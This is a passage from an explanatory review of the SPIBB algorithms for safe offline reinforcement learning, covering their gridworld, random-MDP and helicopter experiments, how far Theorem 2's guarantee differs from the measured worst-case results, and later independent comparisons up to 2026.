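| Π_b-SPIBB | Close behind | Slightly behind Π_≤b-SPIBB |
| RaMDP | Among the two best | Below the baseline on small datasets |
| HCPI | Slightly better than Basic RL on large datasets | Nearly safe |
| Basic RL | Above the baseline, but far from the best policy | Very poor, at times even on large datasets |
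| Robust MDP | Worse than Basic RL | Too low to appear on the chart |

Robust MDP did badly because its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were plentiful, and ignored the goal.

RaMDP and HCPI needed settings far from those recommended in theory. RaMDP subtracts κ/√N from the reward of a pair with N observations. By the paper's calculation, κ should in theory be about 100, but RaMDP worked well only at 0.003. At 0.004 its policies avoided the area around the goal, and at 0.002 it behaved like Basic RL. HCPI offered the best compromise at a nominal confidence of 10%. RaMDP and Robust MDP also include a safety test for deciding whether to deploy the new policy. No policy passed the test in these experiments, so the table shows their results without it.

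The SPIBB thresholds are also far too low to give a useful bound. But both algorithms worked over a wide range of thresholds, whereas RaMDP went from too risky to too conservative when κ changed by just 0.002. This matters to users who can't tune the setting because they can't measure the true performance.

### Data from a random policy

In the second experiment, the data came from a policy that chooses all four actions equally often. The grid and the baseline that the algorithms copy for rare pairs stayed the same. Both algorithms still clearly outperformed the other methods, but neither was completely safe with N∧ ≤ 10 and at most 20 trajectories. Π_b-SPIBB now did slightly better than Π_≤b-SPIBB.

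Laroche and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of a helpful bias. When the baseline collects the data, a low count suggests that an action is bad, because the baseline tends to prefer good ones. In random data, a low count is due only to chance, so dropping a rare action is no longer likely to help.

Suppose a square has 40 recorded visits, including 9 attempts at going right and 12 at going up. With N∧ = 10, going right is bootstrapped, although the baseline goes right 45% of the time. If bad luck in those nine attempts makes right look worse than up, Π_≤b-SPIBB drops right completely, while Π_b-SPIBB keeps it at 45%. If the baseline had collected the data, about 18 of the 40 visits would have been attempts at going right, so neither algorithm would have evaluated it from so few observations.

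The random policy also produces much longer trajectories, taking about 107 moves on average to reach the goal. Ten trajectories therefore contain about 11 observations per state-action pair instead of two. At a threshold of 10 or less, many pairs then have barely enough observations to be free, which may be why both algorithms were less safe here. Basic RL benefited from the even coverage. Its performance no longer dipped as the dataset grew, and it became safe at 100 trajectories, when the average pair had about 110 observations.

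Theorem 2 doesn't cover this experiment, because the theorem requires data collected with the baseline. However, a uniform random policy violates that condition only mildly. It takes every action equally often, so a large dataset will include any harmful action that the baseline often takes. Collecting data with a policy that avoids some of the baseline's most frequent actions would be a harder test.

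### Random MDPs and better baselines

A single grid could happen to suit SPIBB, so the third experiment generated a new MDP for every run. Each state has four actions, and each action leads to one of four states with random probabilities. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, the state hardest to reach from the start. The main text gives 50 states and the appendix 25, but the appendix also reports that changing the size made little difference in preliminary tests.

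The experiment also varied the quality of the baseline through a parameter η between 0.1 and 0.9:

ρ(π_b, M) = η × (performance of the best policy) + (1 − η) × (performance of a uniform random policy)

For example, if the best policy scores 0.6 and the random one 0.2, the baseline scores 0.24 with η = 0.1 and 0.56 with η = 0.9. The study normalises scores to make results comparable across MDPs, with 0 as the baseline's performance and 1 as the best policy's.

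With η = 0.1, the baseline was so poor that caution was a disadvantage. Basic RL and RaMDP performed best, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. The SPIBB algorithms copied too much of the bad baseline on small datasets but caught up on larger ones.

A strong baseline is much harder to improve safely. With η = 0.9 and N∧ = 10, Π_≤b-SPIBB had the highest mean performance, followed by RaMDP, Π_b-SPIBB and Basic RL. Laroche and colleagues describe only the two SPIBB algorithms as safe in the worst 1% of runs. Across all values of η, they found RaMDP unsafe with strong baselines or small datasets, but judged Π_≤b-SPIBB safe everywhere. In a separate test with η = 0.9, Π_≤b-SPIBB became slightly unsafe when the threshold N∧ was too low.

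The way the study built its baselines probably helped Π_≤b-SPIBB. The study started from the true values of the actions under the best policy and gave better actions higher probabilities. It then shifted probability from the best action to random other actions until performance dropped to the target. The first step makes bad actions rare, a pattern that Π_≤b-SPIBB exploits. But a real baseline may give a good action a low probability because its designer didn't know how good it was.

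### Did the theory predict the losses?

With η = 0.9, the SPIBB algorithms could reach a normalised score of −0.5 in the worst 1% of runs and still count as safe. Laroche and colleagues write that this performance is still good and that Theorem 2 predicts the loss.

The first claim is reasonable. With η = 0.9, the gap between the baseline and the best policy is a tenth of the gap between the random policy and the best one. The best policy scores about 0.6 on average, so the baseline is at most about 0.06 below it. A normalised loss of 0.5 is half of that gap, or at most about 0.03 points.

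The second claim is much weaker than it sounds, because the error allowance calculated earlier for N∧ = 10 is so large that any loss would be consistent with the theorem. For the bound to limit the loss to 0.03 in an MDP with 50 states, N∧ would have to be about 610 million. The theorem also does not cover Π_≤b-SPIBB.

The word "safe" also has a looser meaning in this passage than in the heatmaps. A score of −0.5 doesn't count as a failure here, although any score below zero does in the heatmaps. The stricter meaning suits a user who needs the new policy to be at least as good as the baseline.

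### Why a good 1%-CVaR is not the theorem's guarantee

A 1%-CVaR above the baseline is strong evidence about the process in which researchers measured it. It suggests that Π_b-SPIBB or Π_≤b-SPIBB would meet the safety criterion there with ζ = 0 and δ = 0.01, which is far better than Theorem 2 can guarantee at the same threshold. However, the theorem applies to every finite MDP that meets its conditions, including untested ones.

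Measured safety depends on the choice of process, as the earlier example with waiting and action c shows. With three recorded uses of c, Π_≤b-SPIBB drops it in 73% of datasets and then scores 2, while the baseline scores 4.3. On a benchmark built from that process and such datasets, the 1%-CVaR of Π_≤b-SPIBB would be 2. Π_b-SPIBB would score exactly 4.3 in every run because it has only one free action and must copy the baseline. In the grid and the random MDPs, no single rare action matters as much as c, because reaching the goal is the only source of reward and an agent that misses it can try again.

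In the random MDPs, the 1%-CVaR also averages over different MDPs. If an algorithm always failed in one MDP out of 500 and never in the others, only 0.2% of the runs would fail, but a user with that type of MDP would get a worse policy every time. Theorem 2 holds with confidence 1 − δ for each MDP separately, so this user would have the same protection as any other.

The number of runs also limits what an experiment can detect. With 1,000 runs, the 1%-CVaR is the average of only the ten worst results, and a failure that occurs in one dataset out of 2,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing. With 100,000 runs, the same failure would appear about 50 times.

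A user with a single dataset can't measure the 1%-CVaR, which requires the true MDP and many more datasets. They can only assume that their process resembles the benchmarks closely enough for the same threshold to work. Theorem 2 doesn't depend on that assumption, since the user can calculate ζ from the dataset and the known limits on the return.

### A task with continuous states

Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB-DQN, the neural-network version of Π_b-SPIBB, on the helicopter task. The helicopter starts with a random speed in one corner of a square area and can accelerate forwards, backwards or not at all along each of two axes. The episode ends when it leaves the area or goes too fast. Leaving near the opposite corner earns up to 10 points, and excessive speed loses 1 point. The baseline comes from a network whose training they stopped early.

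Ordinary DQN, trained on the same data without bootstrapping, was clearly worse than the baseline on average. In the worst 10% of runs, it scored −1, the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN had a higher mean than the baseline at every threshold from 1 upwards, and a higher 10%-CVaR at every threshold from 8 upwards. These thresholds apply to pseudo-counts, so they aren't directly comparable with those for the grid.

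The researchers also varied how much random noise affected the helicopter's movement. With less noise, the baseline performed much better, so SPIBB-DQN had less room to improve on it. With more noise, flying accurately became too difficult, but SPIBB-DQN still improved safely on the baseline.

This experiment is much smaller than the others. For each dataset size, it has 20 datasets with 15 training runs on each, which makes 300 runs per threshold. The worst 10% are 30 runs, which could all come from two unlucky datasets. The study also predates many current offline methods, such as conservative Q-learning from 2020, so it doesn't compare SPIBB-DQN with them.

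### Later comparisons

In 2022, Scholl and colleagues independently tested both variants, with 10,000 runs on each of two benchmarks. One was the random MDPs with 50 states and η = 0.9, but after building the baseline, they turned another state into a second goal that also gives a reward of 1. The baseline's probabilities don't reflect this goal, so an action that it rarely takes may now be a good one. This makes the test less favourable to Π_≤b-SPIBB than the original.

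The other benchmark was Wet Chicken, which involves a boat near a waterfall. The baseline acts randomly 10% of the time and scores 29.8, while a uniform random policy scores 20.7 and the best policy scores 43.1. Both variants used tuned thresholds of 10 on the random MDPs and 7 on Wet Chicken.

In experiments by Scholl and colleagues, methods that lower the value of uncertain actions generally had the highest mean performance, while methods that restrict the set of policies did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data. Among the methods that restrict policies, Π_b-SPIBB and Π_≤b-SPIBB came last on both benchmarks, behind all three soft versions of SPIBB, which allow small changes even for uncertain actions. Scholl and colleagues rank the two original variants together, so their ranking doesn't confirm the advantage of Π_≤b-SPIBB that Laroche and colleagues had found.

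The results support the idea behind Π_≤b-SPIBB. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which counts only increases in probability towards its cap, had the best results of the SPIBB family on both benchmarks, in the mean and in the 1%-CVaR. Its cap on both benchmarks was half that of Approx-Soft-SPIBB, which counts decreases too. Every increase for one action requires an equal decrease for others, so if all the actions in a state were equally uncertain, counting only the increases would halve the total and the two rules would allow the same policies. The rules differ only when some actions are more uncertain than others. Counting only the increases then makes it easier to move away from uncertain actions and harder to move towards them, much as in Π_≤b-SPIBB.

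Of the two algorithms, *More for Less* (2023) tests only Π_b-SPIBB, with 1,000 runs for each dataset size. It repeats the gridworld study with the same baseline and adds two benchmarks, Wet Chicken and Resource Gathering, which has 376 states. In Resource Gathering, the baseline follows the best policy except that it takes each other action with a probability of 0.00001. Basic RL was unreliable on all three benchmarks, with worst-case averages well below the baseline at several dataset sizes. As on the grid, lowering the threshold reduced the data needed on the other two benchmarks, roughly in proportion to the reduction in the threshold.

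*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares ordinary SPIBB with a shielded version that rules out risky actions. Its experiments use the Π_b-SPIBB rule with thresholds of 3 and 7, estimate the baseline from the data, and consist of 1,000 runs. In one benchmark, Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross a grid of 64 squares without falling into a hole. On small datasets, the policies from ordinary SPIBB didn't reach the goal and included unsafe actions, while the shielded version almost always avoided them.

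This result doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which only compares the new policy with the baseline. The Frozen Lake baseline was an equal mixture of a sensible rule and random moves, so it could fall into holes too. SPIBB copies the baseline wherever data are scarce. The difference between runs with and without the shield was largest in a Pacman-like maze with about 118,000 states. At every dataset size, the average score of the worst 1% of runs with the shield was higher than the average of all runs without it.

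Π_≤b-SPIBB appears to have no published replication from 2025 or 2026, so the 2022 comparison is still its most recent independent test among these studies.
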